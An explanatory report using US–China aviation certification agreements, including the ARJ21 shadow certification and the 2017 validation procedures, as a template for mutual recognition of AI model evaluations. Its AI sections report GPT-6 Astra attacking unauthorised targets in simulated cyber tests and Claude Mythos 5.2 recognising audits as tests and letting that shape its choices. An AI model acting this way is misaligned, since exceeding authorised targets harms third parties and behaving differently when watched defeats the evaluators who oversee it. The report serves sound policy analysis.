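# The US–China Bilateral Aviation Safety Agreement as a template for mutual recognition of AI model evaluations

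## What mutual recognition means for aircraft and for AI models

The US–China Bilateral Aviation Safety Agreement, signed in Washington on 20 October 2005, commits the two governments to work towards accepting each other's safety approvals of aircraft, engines, propellers and parts. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC) carry it out, and in 2017 they agreed on detailed procedures for aircraft and parts. In such an arrangement, known as mutual recognition, each state relies on the other's safety findings instead of repeating the work.

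AI has since given the two governments a similar problem. Companies in both countries release frontier models, meaning general-purpose models that are among the most capable of their time, and some of these may help a user make a weapon or break into a network. Each government has reason to want to know how dangerous the other country's models are. Whether Washington and Beijing could rely on each other's model evaluations, and whether that would be any easier than testing models together, depends heavily on politics and on exactly what one regulator accepts when it accepts another's work.

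### Why a state would repeat the tests

By default, a regulator repeats the exporting country's work before approving a foreign aircraft, because it did not watch the original tests and must answer to its own public if the aircraft crashes. It may also know of local conditions that the exporting country's regulator has no reason to think about. For example, a country with bad household wiring has grounds for testing imported toasters in its own laboratories, even if its written rules match the exporter's word for word.

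Without mutual recognition, certifying an aircraft for export is expensive. In a circular on earlier agreements of this kind, the FAA (1982) warned that without them manufacturers would have to repeat certification testing and analysis for each importing country, with no credit for work already done at home. A design on sale in ten foreign countries would go through eleven assessments. The preamble to the 2005 text, the FAA's *Agreement for Promotion of Aviation Safety*, includes the same burden among its motives. Recognition also saves importing regulators time, because their engineers can do other work instead of rechecking a wing.

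An importing state that relies on another regulator's assessment risks inheriting its mistakes. Roughly, reliance makes sense when a second assessment would cost more than the harm it could be expected to prevent. That expected harm is the chance that the first regulator missed a dangerous fault that a second assessment would catch, multiplied by the damage the fault would do. A certificate doesn't show that chance, so a regulator has to estimate it from what it knows of the other regulator. This is why the 2005 agreement has the FAA and the CAAC study each other's standards and systems before they accept anything. Reliance also means that the importing state's engineers, having never examined a design, know less about it if something later goes wrong.

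### Four kinds of cooperation

People use "mutual recognition" loosely, for arrangements that place quite different obligations on a state. Suppose, for example, that the two countries have different rules on how long a cabin seat must resist fire.

The United States could accept the Chinese *standard*. A seat that meets the Chinese rule may then fly in American aircraft, because American officials judge that the rule protects passengers about as well as their own. This is usually called equivalence.

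The FAA could instead accept Chinese *findings*. The American rule stays in force, the CAAC checks the seat against it, and the FAA accepts the CAAC's conclusion that the seat complies. In its work on regional trade agreements, the OECD likewise distinguishes the equivalence of technical regulations from the recognition of "conformity assessment", the trade term for checking a product against a rule.

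Accepting a *test laboratory* is narrower. A Chinese laboratory burns the seat and reports a time, and the FAA accepts that measurement but decides for itself whether the seat passes. This arrangement depends on the laboratory's competence. The World Trade Organization's rule, quoted in ILAC's *The World Trade Organization’s Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, requires that competence to be "adequate and enduring" and counts accreditation (a check on the laboratory by an outside body) as evidence.

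In *joint testing*, evaluators from two or more states examine the same product together, or run an agreed test in parallel and compare results, so no state has to rely on another's findings.

Aviation agreements are mostly about accepting a partner's findings. In its answers to common questions about the 2017 procedures, the FAA (2018) says the purpose of any such agreement is to rely on the partner's system as far as possible while still making sure that the product meets the importer's own requirements. In practice, though, accepting findings first requires some agreement on standards. Under the 2005 agreement, the two regulators write procedures for a technical field only once they judge each other's standards, rules and systems in that field to be sufficiently equivalent or compatible. For AI models, there is much less agreement on standards to start from.

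### How an aircraft gets its approvals

The Chicago Convention of 1944, the treaty behind international civil aviation, divides responsibility for an aircraft among states according to their roles. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that looks after the treaty, organizes its airworthiness manual by those roles.

The manufacturer first applies for approval of the design to the regulator of the country where it designed the aircraft, known as the state of design. That regulator checks drawings, calculations, and ground and flight test results against its airworthiness rules. If the design complies, the regulator issues a type certificate, which covers every aircraft of that type.

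The state of manufacture, usually also the state of design, then checks that the factory can build copies that match the design and issues a production certificate. According to the FAA, when an American design has its final assembly in China, the CAAC alone issues and oversees the production certificate, while the American side typically remains responsible for major design changes and the design's safety in service.

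Each finished aircraft also needs its own certificate of airworthiness from the state of registry, the country where the aircraft is registered. According to the ICAO manual, the certificate means that this particular aircraft conforms to its approved design and is in condition for safe operation.

Once the aircraft enters service, regulators take on the duties of continued airworthiness, which are tracking faults, sharing information about them and ordering repairs. The state of design monitors the safety of the type worldwide, decides whether a fault requires a compulsory repair and informs the states of registry. Each state of registry oversees the aircraft on its own register. SofemaOnline's *Airworthiness Considerations in Conformity with DOC 9760 Requirements* lists approving maintenance programmes and major repairs among its tasks. Regulators therefore continue to exchange information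 long after approval, and a state that accepts a foreign design depends on the state of design to keep monitoring it and reporting faults for as long as the type flies.

The Convention already contains one kind of mutual recognition. Article 33, which South Africa quoted to the ICAO assembly in *Enhancing Regulatory Capacity Through Recognition of Equivalence*, requires states to recognise a certificate of airworthiness from the state of registry if the requirements behind it were at least as strict as the international minimum. So a Chinese-registered airliner can land in Los Angeles on its Chinese certificate. Annex 8 to the Convention sets that minimum, and SofemaOnline's *Introduction to ICAO Annex 8 Role & Purpose* describes its use in recognising certificates for flights into and over other states' territory.

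If an American airline wants to buy the same airliner and put it on the American register, however, the aircraft must conform to a type design that the FAA itself has approved. Bilateral agreements provide a way to get that approval. The regulator of the country of design, called the certificating authority, approves the design first. The importing country's regulator, called the validating authority, then issues its own approval, a step known as validation. The 2017 procedures govern how much of the first regulator's work it may re-examine.

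### What a model evaluation is

A model evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it tends to behave or how well its safeguards work. No treaty assigns responsibility for these evaluations. Developers do most of them, government institutes and private evaluators do some, and all three may test the same model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, contains the company's own tests, along with sections on work by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and by Apollo Research, a private evaluator.

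OpenAI assessed GPT-6 Astra's cyber capability, while AISI assessed how the model behaved. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the model reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in the company's risk framework. This means that, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. For *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), AISI ran simulated cyber tests before the public release and counted how often the model attacked targets it was not authorised to attack. It did so more often than two earlier OpenAI models.

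The main finding in SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) concerned safeguards. SecureBio, a private evaluator of biological risks, received access to the model on 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. One of its tests asks a model for help in evading the screening that companies apply to orders for synthetic DNA. With OpenAI's external filters switched off, an early version of the model refused only 2.1% of these requests, whereas earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. The model had also refused these requests throughout testing when the normal filters were on.

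SecureBio could find this gap only because OpenAI let it test versions that the public never gets, including one with no biological safeguards. Most serious evaluations need similar access. With only the public product, an evaluator cannot tell whether a model is refusing a dangerous question or is unable to answer it, much as an aircraft inspector could learn little about a plane's safety by flying as a passenger. Evaluators also have to bring out a model's full ability through prompting, tools and sometimes further training. This is called elicitation, and a low score after poor elicitation is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.

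Companies usually publish the results in a system card, which Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* defines as a technical report on how a company developed, evaluated and deployed an AI system. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, is a fair example of the statements evaluations produce. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use such weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts a team would need to develop a new weapon of this kind. Anthropic ran most of the tests in-house, some on an earlier version with safeguards removed, and outside experts took part.

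| Test | Result for Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic's yardstick |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | 0.81 and 0.87 | Notable above 0.80 |
| Virology questions with images | 0.58 | Human experts averaged 0.221 |
| Evading DNA-order screening | Met all criteria for 1 of 10 pathogens | Low concern begins at 10 of 10 |
| Biology experts' rating of the help it gave | Median 2 out of 4 | 4 means comparable to a world-leading expert |

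Based on this and other evidence, Anthropic decided to treat the model as having CB-1 capabilities as a precaution, and concluded that it does not cross CB-2. It holds the judgement "with some uncertainty". The evidence is mixed. In one exercise, teams of biologists used the model to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease, and graders could not reliably tell the plans of general microbiologists from those of plant specialists, which suggests the model may substitute for expertise. Anthropic weighed this against the model's weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and tendency to make mistakes that only an expert would catch.

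This is a reasonable way to reach a view, but it is very different from type certification. A type certificate records a regulator's finding that a design meets published rules, whereas the system card records a manufacturer's judgement of its own product against its own thresholds. In *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, outside reviewers urged Anthropic to develop new CB-2 tests with third parties and to conduct independent risk assessments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with Anthropic that the next model also stays below CB-2, but complained that the company had not explained what higher score would have crossed the threshold. The scores alone do not determine whether a model has crossed it, so a foreign government that accepted such a finding would be accepting the judgement of the people who made it.

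Two other differences between aircraft and AI models matter for mutual recognition. First, AI models, unlike aircraft, may behave differently when they are being inspected. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's figure that in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, Claude Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and let that shape a choice it made. Anthropic did not estimate how much this changed the results, or in which direction. Second, AI models are replaced faster. A type certificate can stay in use for decades, but Anthropic introduced the successor to Mythos 5.1 on 9 November, ten weeks after the Mythos 5.1 system card (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

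### What each option asks a state to reveal and to trust

Neither government is obliged to cooperate on AI model evaluations. Even the trade rules in the *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization* let each country protect its essential security interests, and both governments consider AI one of theirs.

Countries would also want recognition for a different reason. In aviation, the importing regulator could repeat the tests, and recognition saves that expense. Repeating a model evaluation would cost much less, if SecureBio's 18 days are typical. But a foreign government can test a model without its safeguards only if the developer provides that version or publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), which lets anyone remove the safeguards. For closed models, the other country's finding may therefore be the only good evidence available.

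Under mutual recognition, the American government would send China a finding about an American model, but not the model itself, with enough information about the tests and the testers to make the finding credible. China would do the same. This would reveal fairly little but require a great deal of trust. Each side would have to trust that the other's evaluators are competent, that the developer gave them the real model, that officials would report a bad result about one of their own country's leading companies, and that they would disclose any danger discovered after release.

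In joint testing, by contrast, each side's evaluators see the results for themselves and need not defer to anyone's judgement. But someone has to supply the model, perhaps with its safeguards off, and someone the tests. Good tests for biological or cyber weapons reveal what a government knows and worries about, and skilled elicitation reveals how much that government can get out of a model. Each side must trust the other not to exploit what it sees and not to hold back its best methods. The two could reduce the risk by testing a model that is already public, as government AI institutes have done in joint exercises, but they would then learn nothing directly about the closed models that worry them most.

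The United States and China both want to keep secrets, which seems to favor recognition, but they also doubt each other's word, which seems to favor joint testing. Experience in aviation suggests that recognition takes work too, because regulators had to build trust first. The FAA describes a joint review of the certification system that lasts several years and comes before an agreement on procedures. It also describes shadow certification, in which its staff judge a foreign regulator by observing it certify an aircraft in its own country. The equivalent for AI would be for American evaluators to observe Chinese evaluators testing a Chinese model, and for Chinese evaluators to observe American tests of an American model. This would reveal nearly as much as joint testing.

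## The ARJ21 regional jet and the American assessment of China's regulator

The FAA ran a shadow certification of the CAAC from 2010 to early 2015, using the ARJ21, a Chinese regional jet with up to 90 seats. The CAAC did not get the endorsement it wanted, and the jet did not get an American type certificate. Yet in 2017 the two regulators agreed to consider each other's approvals for every class of aircraft, including airliners. The Chinese side had reason to expect a better result from the ARJ21 assessment, because an earlier one using a much smaller aircraft had ended better.

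### The 1991 agreement and the Y-12

American officials helped build the Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC), the regulator they later assessed. *Celebrating a History of Excellence*, by the FAA's historian, Kraus (2010), reports that a Chinese delegation took a five-week course on the FAA's airworthiness methods in 1982, and that the FAA then offered to help China write its regulations. In March 1986 the two agencies signed a memorandum on technical cooperation. Over the next few years the CAAC stopped running airlines day to day and became mainly a regulator, modelled on the FAA.

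In October 1991 the United States and China added a bilateral airworthiness agreement. Its Schedule of Implementation Procedures set out which products each side would accept from the other, and on what conditions. *What does The China-US IPA Bring to China* (Huang, 2019), an analysis from the Civil Aviation Management Institute of China, describes the terms as completely unequal. China accepted almost every class of American product. The United States accepted no Chinese designs, and promised to recognise Chinese design approvals only once it had confirmed that the Chinese system could produce results equivalent to its own.

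China still checked American aircraft before accepting them. The FAA's *People's Republic of China* (2010), a guide for exporters, describes the procedure. The manufacturer applied through the FAA and enclosed its American type certificate and a checklist showing how the design met each rule. A CAAC team then did an engineering review in the United States and could ask for test reports. The CAAC therefore had regular practice reading American certification files, while the FAA saw very few Chinese ones.

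The manufacturer of the Y-12, a small twin-turboprop built in Harbin, applied with the CAAC in September 1992 for FAA approval under Part 23, the American rules for small aeroplanes. To meet those rules, the manufacturer developed the Y-12 IV from its existing Y-12 II, with a larger, reshaped wing and stronger landing gear. In March 1995 the Y-12 IV became the first aircraft both designed and produced in China to receive an American type certificate, the trade news service FlightGlobal reported at the time. An FAA official told FlightGlobal that the programme had been a "vehicle" for demonstrating that the CAAC's system was compatible with Part 23.

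The Y-12 project produced both an American certificate for the aircraft and American confidence in the regulator. From 1995 the United States slightly widened the list of Chinese products it would accept. According to Huang, the list in early 2017 still covered only small aeroplanes of up to 5,670 kilograms, commuter aircraft and five kinds of equipment. Before a class could be added, the CAAC had to pass a shadow certification on a first project in that class. Until then, no Chinese manufacturer in the class could apply to the FAA.

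Airliners fall under Part 25, the stricter American rules for large aeroplanes. In 1995 the FAA was already shadowing the CAAC's work on one such aircraft, the YD-7, which was derived from an older Chinese turboprop. But airliners stayed off the list, and the CAAC had to try again with the ARJ21.

### What the FAA watched

In its answers on the 2017 procedures, the FAA admits that a shadow certification can look very similar to a full technical validation, the most thorough kind. In both, engineers may attend the same tests and read the same reports. But it explains that a successful validation ends with an American certificate for the aircraft, while a successful shadow certification gives the FAA a favourable opinion of the regulator, on which it can base an agreement.

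The CAAC first set the requirements that the ARJ21 had to meet. An FAA spokesman told FlightGlobal in 2011 that the agency would observe tests, review certification data and sit in on meetings between the CAAC and the manufacturer, Comac, a state-owned company founded in 2008.

The FAA examined only some of the tests, but it followed those closely. Luo Ronghuai, who ran the ARJ21 programme at Comac, said in a World Economic Forum interview, *The future of China's first homegrown commercial jet*, that FAA staff reviewed each test's basis, written plan, method, equipment and result. These tests covered flight in natural ice, static loading of the airframe on the ground, braking at maximum energy and minimum unstick speed, the lowest speed at which the aircraft can safely leave the runway. The reviewers also judged how well the CAAC understood and applied American standards, according to *Jet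 closer to market-entry clearance* (Wang, 2015). If they found problems, the CAAC had to correct them and report back. If the CAAC passed, Comac could apply for an American type certificate.

Shen Xiaoming, the head of the CAAC's ARJ21 certification team, told Wang that the FAA had randomly inspected 53 of more than 300 tests. This is a sensible way to judge a regulator. Suppose that the CAAC had mishandled 15 tests out of 300. A random sample of 53 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time, and an attentive observer would probably notice. As a way to judge an aircraft it would be far too thin. If the CAAC had mishandled a single test, and that test concealed a dangerous fault, the FAA would have had only an 18% chance of looking at it. (Luo's account suggests that the FAA chose the tests rather than drawing them at random. If it chose the hardest, its chances were somewhat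 better, but it still left most of the work unseen.)

### Five years with the ARJ21

Work on the ARJ21 began in 2002, and the jet first flew in November 2008, according to GE Aerospace's *CF34-10A-Powered ARJ21 Regional Jet Certified by CAAC* (2014). The FAA was involved well before the shadowing. Kraus writes that from 2006 to August 2008 its staff observed tests, commented on test plans and trained their Chinese counterparts on the job. In March 2007 the agency posted a test pilot and two systems engineers to Shanghai, and an inspector and a structures engineer to Beijing.

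A legal dispute then nearly stopped the cooperation. In 2008 the US Departments of State and Justice began requiring any foreign body receiving FAA technical assistance to indemnify the American government against resulting claims. The CAAC replied that amending the 1986 memorandum could take several years, because the foreign ministry and the State Council would have to approve it. In July 2009 the FAA cancelled a training workshop. Officials eventually designed the next stage as a "technical evaluation", which needed no liability clause, and signed an annex authorising the FAA to review how the CAAC was certifying the ARJ21. The shadowing began at the start of 2010.

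More than 90% of China's airworthiness rules overlap with the American ones, and some are direct translations, according to the Chinese state media outlet Huanqiu (2017), so the written rules were not the main obstacle. But the rules specify an outcome without saying how to test for it. Shen told Wang that the CAAC had never certified a jet of this kind, did not know how to design the tests, and had to work out each one from scratch. It had 275 people working on certification across all its projects. The FAA was therefore assessing the CAAC's skill and judgement, which China could not acquire by translating American regulations.

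The CAAC had several problems with the aircraft to assess. Suppliers told Reuters (2012) that the wing broke in a stress test in mid-2010 before the load reached the required level. Tests the following year found faults in the avionics and wiring. The icing trials took the longest. Comac spent four years flying in Xinjiang, in the far northwest of China, without finding enough natural ice to finish them, then completed them in Canada in about two weeks in 2014. Other tests went better. FAA staff attended the flutter tests, which check for dangerous vibration at speed and ended successfully in August 2011. The emergency evacuation tests passed a joint review by the two regulators in September 2012, according to AIN's *Comac Keeps Faith in ARJ21 Despite Slow Progress* (2013).

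Meanwhile, the FAA told Reuters that it would not consider accepting Chinese certification of the C919, Comac's larger airliner, until it had finished assessing the CAAC on the ARJ21.

The CAAC issued the ARJ21's type certificate on 30 December 2014, based on 3,418 reports totalling 300,000 pages. Comac delivered the first aircraft to Chengdu Airlines in November 2015, and it entered service in 2016. Without an American certificate, the jet could fly only in China and in some Asian, African and South American countries that recognised the Chinese one. The jet, since renamed the C909, still had no FAA certificate in December 2021, according to RSIS (2021), a Singapore school of international studies.

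### Why the jet got no American certificate

In early 2015 the Chinese participants still sounded hopeful. Shen said the review was continuing and an agreement would follow. Luo said the review had finished and the Americans would start another audit, this time on recognition. Later that year, people familiar with the programme told Govindasamy and Miller of Reuters that tensions had grown in 2014 over technical and bureaucratic issues, and that the process had ended in early 2015 without the FAA endorsing the CAAC's procedures. Huang, writing from inside the Chinese system, likewise says the shadowing brought no direct positive result.

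People close to Comac blamed the FAA, telling Govindasamy and Miller that the CAAC found the Americans too rigid and that the FAA was stalling partly for political and economic reasons. According to a 2015 FlightGlobal report, some Comac insiders suspected a commercial motive because the C919 would eventually compete with the Boeing 737.

The FAA replied that the ARJ21 was never meant to receive an American certificate through the shadow process, and that Comac planned a derivative model to meet American standards. This is correct about procedure, since shadow certification doesn't produce a type certificate, but it doesn't answer the complaint. Comac needed the CAAC to pass before it could apply for a certificate, and it clearly wanted one. AIN's *China pushes towards delayed ARJ-21 certification* (2011) reported that Comac hoped FAA approval would follow the Chinese certificate. Comac may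 already have applied. Testimony in 2010 to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, stated that China had petitioned the FAA to certify the jet, and the consultancy AirInsight later wrote that the FAA had an application. The Y-12 precedent also gave people at Comac some reason to expect a certificate.

Whether politics delayed the assessment is harder to settle. Neither the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, nor the Transportation Department's inspector general appears to have published a review of it. The accusation comes from anonymous people with an interest in the aircraft. American commercial interests were also divided, since General Electric, Honeywell and Rockwell Collins supplied the ARJ21 and would have gained from foreign sales. An American development agency had paid for some of the CAAC's help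 with certifying it.

There is better evidence of technical trouble. *Country Studies*, from the US International Trade Administration, attributed the delays to regulatory issues and inexperience in manufacturing. In 2014 the research organisation RAND judged that Comac could not yet build a jet to international certification standards, as reported in Bellamy (2014), *China Facing Commercial Aviation Problems, Claims RAND Report*. Both assessments were mainly of the manufacturer, though, and a regulator can do its job well on a bad aircraft, for example by refusing to certify a weak wing.

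The FAA's *Areas for Further Technical Confidence Building* (30 November 2017) is the closest thing to an official verdict on the CAAC itself. It lists the subjects on which the FAA was not yet ready to rely fully on Chinese findings. The list is much shorter for small aeroplanes, where the FAA had the Y-12 as evidence, than for airliners.

| Class of product | What the FAA had to go on | What it still wanted to examine in new designs |
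|---|---|---|
| Small aeroplanes | Approval of the Y-12 IV | Jets, aerobatic aeroplanes and particular features of others, such as composite structures |
| Airliners | Shadowing on the ARJ21 | All rules on flight performance and handling, most on construction, engines and systems, and 11 on structures |
| Helicopters, engines and propellers | No accepted Chinese design | The whole of the first application |

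The exceptions in the airliner section suggest that the FAA had real technical reservations, although they do not rule out political delay in 2014 as well. The list leaves out the rules on flutter, emergency evacuation and basic structural strength, and FAA staff had followed ARJ21 tests in all three areas. It includes ice protection and take-off speeds, although the FAA had followed those tests too. The FAA does not give its reasons, and it wrote the list more than two years after the shadowing stopped. But an agency that only wanted to block a competitor to Boeing would have had little reason to accept Chinese findings on flutter while doubting them on ice, so the list looks like the work of engineers who were satisfied with some of what they saw.

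### Why the FAA signed in 2017

The new procedures took effect on 17 October 2017. In its announcement, the FAA (2017) cited the compatibility of the two certification systems and the commitment that both governments had made in 2005. A reporter named He, at the Shanghai news site Kankanews, credited the growing ability of China's industry and regulator, and said the talks had taken five years. Huanqiu said politics might have helped, since President Trump was about to visit Beijing and wanted to reduce the trade deficit, but considered technical ability the decisive factor. An industry analyst quoted by Mo (2017), in *China, U.S. Agree on Standards for Aviation Design*, called the deal significant "at least symbolically".

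Huang explains how the FAA could sign an agreement covering airliners and then, six weeks later, list most of the airliner rules as areas of doubt. After the shadowing ended, the CAAC set up one working group to deal with the problems that the FAA had left open and another to keep negotiating. The FAA had been reorganising its certification service since 2009, including its work with foreign regulators. It eventually agreed to stop requiring shadow certification and to open every class of product to Chinese applications. In return, it could examine the first Chinese product in each class as widely and deeply as it liked, and could look again at the riskier parts of later ones.

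The FAA moved its checks from before the application to after it. Chinese manufacturers gained the right to apply in every class, including airliners, but Huang concludes that getting an airliner such as the C919 approved became no easier technically. The FAA could sign without deciding that the CAAC was its equal, because the new procedures did not require the FAA to treat it as one.

For AI, this suggests that two governments could agree on procedures before they fully trust each other's evaluators, provided that each may still check the areas where it has doubts. Finding those areas for the ARJ21 alone took about five years, during which FAA staff attended tests, read the data and sat in on the manufacturer's meetings with its regulator. An AI developer would release many models in that time, and evaluators would have to keep changing their tests. Observers would need to judge how well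 the evaluators adapt from one model to the next, which the FAA never had to do with the ARJ21.

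## The 2005 agreement and the 2017 procedures for accepting findings

In the 2005 agreement, the two countries mainly promise to "facilitate" acceptance of each other's approvals. The agreement does not by itself require either country to accept any aircraft. The FAA's published English text is five pages long. A manufacturer that wants to sell an aircraft in the other country has to follow the 2017 procedures, which are 83 pages long. They cover designs, factories and parts, but not the pilots, repair shops and flight simulators that the governments also had in mind in 2005.

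### What the two governments promised in 2005

Under Article III of the agreement, the FAA and the CAAC first assess each other's standards and systems in six fields, including the airworthiness of aircraft and parts. They then write procedures only for the fields in which they find the standards and systems "sufficiently equivalent or compatible". The procedures must provide for periodic evaluations after the first assessment.

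The agreement does not define "sufficiently", set a deadline, or provide an outside body to settle disagreements, because Article IV leaves every dispute to consultation. In practice, each regulator could delay the second step indefinitely. This suited the FAA, which could keep asking for evidence during the ARJ21 assessment without breaching the agreement. The CAAC had the same freedom but little use for it, because China had accepted almost every class of American product since 1991.

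The regulators signed the airworthiness procedures in 2017, twelve years after the agreement. Huang dates the start of the talks to 2007, so the five years of talks that He reported may cover only the last round. The schedule from the 1990s stayed in force throughout, so existing trade did not depend on the outcome.

Huang traces the two-step design to a 1996 change in US policy. Until then, the FAA used narrow airworthiness agreements, each with a single schedule attached. Afterwards it preferred broad agreements between governments, under which regulators could add procedures for each field when they were ready. Governments can sign such an agreement before their technical staff trust each other, but it has little effect until the staff do. An AI agreement between the US and China could take the same form and stall in the same way.

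### The importer's rules and the exporter's finding

The central rule is paragraph 1.3.1 of the FAA's *Implementation Procedures for Airworthiness* (2017). If one regulator makes a finding in accordance with the other's laws and these procedures, the finding is as valid as if the other regulator had made it.

For a Chinese aircraft with an American buyer, the FAA sets the requirements and the CAAC does most of the checking. The requirements for a design, called its certification basis, are normally the American rules in force on the day the manufacturer applied to the CAAC, plus any extra conditions the FAA considers necessary. When the review is over, the CAAC sends the FAA a one-sentence statement that the aircraft meets the certification basis, and the FAA issues its own certificate. For an American aircraft going to China, the two regulators swap roles.

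The CAAC therefore has to apply both its own rules and the American ones. Since most of them match, one test will often serve for both. Where they differ, the CAAC must also apply the American rule, but it has no authority to decide what that rule means. If the regulators disagree about a requirement, the interpretation of the regulator that issued it prevails.

The FAA agreed that Chinese officials could, under certain conditions, apply the American standard for airliners, but it did not accept any Chinese one. Some commentary in 2017 missed this. Lin Zhijie, an industry analyst, told Mo that "the Chinese regulatory standard is now elevated to the global standard". For a similar arrangement on AI models, each government would need requirements precise enough for the other's evaluators to apply.

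Both regulators authorise private individuals and organisations to make some findings on their behalf, and under the procedures each accepts the other's system for doing so. The CAAC may therefore rely on findings made by a private individual or organisation that the FAA has authorised, rather than by FAA staff.

Noise and exhaust emissions are an exception to the central rule. FAA staff must approve the test plans in advance and attend the tests, and the CAAC likewise bases its findings on tests its own staff have attended. A Chinese manufacturer that applies to the FAA after finishing its noise tests may therefore have to repeat some of them.

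The central rule appears in the same words in the FAA's procedures with Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA, 2021), so it seems to be a standard clause and is not a sign of special trust in the CAAC. The FAA's confidence in a regulator shows instead in how much of that regulator's work it chooses to review.

### Four routes to acceptance

The 2017 procedures provide four routes, each involving more review than the last. When an application is needed, the manufacturer applies through its own regulator, the certificating authority, which proposes a route. The importing country's regulator, the validating authority, may object.

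Under the simplest route, acceptance, the validating authority treats the certificating authority's approval as its own, without any application. Acceptance covers many repairs, many replacement parts, and minor changes to a design that both regulators have already approved. It also covers major changes that affect none of the safety elements and require no new or revised certificate or data sheet.

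Streamlined validation applies to projects that need a new or amended certificate but affect none of the safety elements. The validating authority checks that the file is complete but does no technical review. It issues its approval within 35 working days of acknowledging a complete application, as long as the certificating authority has finished its own work and the manufacturer has paid any fees.

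Thirty-five working days is seven weeks, which is quick for an aircraft that may stay in production for decades but would be slow for an AI model. If Anthropic had applied for a streamlined foreign approval on the date of the Claude Mythos 5.1 system card, the approval could have arrived only three weeks before the model's successor.

In a limited technical validation, the validating authority's engineers examine the design themselves, but only where the safety elements apply.

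In a full technical validation, the validating authority may examine anything. This route is for a type of product that the other country has not submitted before, such as its first helicopter. It is also meant to identify where the certificating authority's work needs further checking, so that later projects can take the limited route. The FAA told manufacturers in 2018 that it had no estimated time for either kind of technical validation, because the length depends on how much it reviews.

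### The 15 safety elements

The safety elements determine whether a project gets a streamlined or a limited validation, and they set the scope of a limited one. The elements reflect roughly five concerns, though the procedures list them without grouping them.

| Concern | Safety elements |
|---|---|
| Something is new | Known technology in a new role; an unconventional use of the product; a new interpretation of a rule or a new way to show compliance; a newly adopted rule; special conditions, which a regulator writes when existing rules do not cover a feature |
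| The standards differ or do not fully apply | Exemptions; alternatives with an equivalent level of safety; significant differences between the two countries' standards; older versions of rules with a documented hazard |
| There may be a known danger | A potential unsafe condition; a concern about similar products in service |
| The change has wide effects | Changes classed as significant; changes to noise or emissions |
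| The validating authority wants to be involved | Items of special emphasis for a whole class of product; areas for further technical confidence building |

Most of these concern the product or the rules, and would matter even if the two regulators trusted each other completely. The areas for further confidence building depend instead on the validating authority's experience with the other regulator.

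Three elements depend on lists that the validating authority draws up in advance: special emphasis items, significant standards differences and areas for confidence building. An authority that has not produced a list cannot use the corresponding element, so it has a good reason to write down its concerns before an application arrives, when the manufacturer can still address them.

The FAA acknowledges that the other 12 involve varying degrees of subjectivity, and expects the certificating authority to use its best judgement. So the CAAC decides first whether a Chinese product needs closer attention from the FAA, and it may be tempted to decide that it doesn't. The main safeguard is that the FAA can dispute the classification, and it has 30 working days from receiving the application to say whether it agrees.

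A new frontier model would probably affect several of the elements about novelty. If the two governments copied this system for AI unchanged, they could rarely use the streamlined route.

### A reading light, a wing and an airliner

The Y-12, the small turboprop that received an American certificate in 1995, illustrates the routes. Suppose its manufacturer wants to fit a different reading light in the cabin. The CAAC approves this as a minor change under its own procedures, and the new light becomes part of the approved design. Nobody applies to the FAA, which may find the light later in a sample audit or may never learn of the change.

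If the manufacturer replaced the metal wing with a composite one, the change would almost certainly count as significant, because it would alter how the aircraft is built. Composite primary structures are also on the FAA's confidence-building list for small aeroplanes. The CAAC would therefore propose a limited technical validation and send the FAA an application package. The package includes a checklist showing how the design meets each rule, a master list of drawings, and papers on any relevant problems the CAAC raised during its own certification.

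FAA staff would then study the design and write a work plan that sets the review's scope (the subjects they will examine) and depth (how closely they will examine each one). The procedures deliberately make close examination difficult. The FAA is supposed to rely on the CAAC "to the maximum extent possible", so if its engineers want to read a test report on the wing, they must give a reason in the plan and get approval from FAA management. The CAAC receives the plan and may hold the FAA to it. An FAA engineer who becomes concerned about the brakes partway through the review must show that one of the safety elements applies to them and get management's approval to add them to the plan.

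This addresses a common problem with mutual recognition fairly well. Officials agree to rely on a partner's work, then repeat all of it by asking one reasonable question after another. It helps only if the safety elements are fairly narrow.

A new Chinese airliner could get a full technical validation, whose scope is not limited to the safety elements. The regulators encourage manufacturers to apply to both at the same time, so that the validating authority can follow the tests as they happen. The FAA would normally fly the aircraft to learn about its design and look for unresolved compliance problems. Before the first aircraft could get an American airworthiness certificate, a separate FAA group would also review pilot training, scheduled maintenance and the list of equipment that may be out of order when the aircraft departs. Even in a full validation, the CAAC would make many of the findings,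 and the FAA would need a work plan.

The manufacturer would also need a potential customer. Neither regulator normally validates a foreign design without "demonstrated market interest", and the application must describe that interest and the proposed delivery schedule. A Chinese company that wanted an American certificate mainly to impress buyers elsewhere might not meet this requirement.

### The FAA's list of areas for further confidence building

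How much the limited route would limit the FAA depends heavily on one safety element. In its list of 30 November 2017, the FAA named the sections of the American airliner rules (subparts A to H) on which it wanted to build further confidence in Chinese findings.

| Subpart | Open to FAA review | Exempt from this element |
|---|---|---|
| A: General | All | None |
| B: Flight | All | None |
| C: Structure | 11 sections, including fatigue, crash loads and lightning | The rest |
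| D: Design and construction | The rest | 24 sections, including brakes, seats, exits and fire protection in the cabin |
| E: Engine installation | The rest | 7 sections, including cooling |
| F: Equipment | The rest | 5 sections, mostly on safety and oxygen equipment |
| G: Operating limits and information | The rest | 3 sections on markings and placards |
| H: Wiring | All | None |

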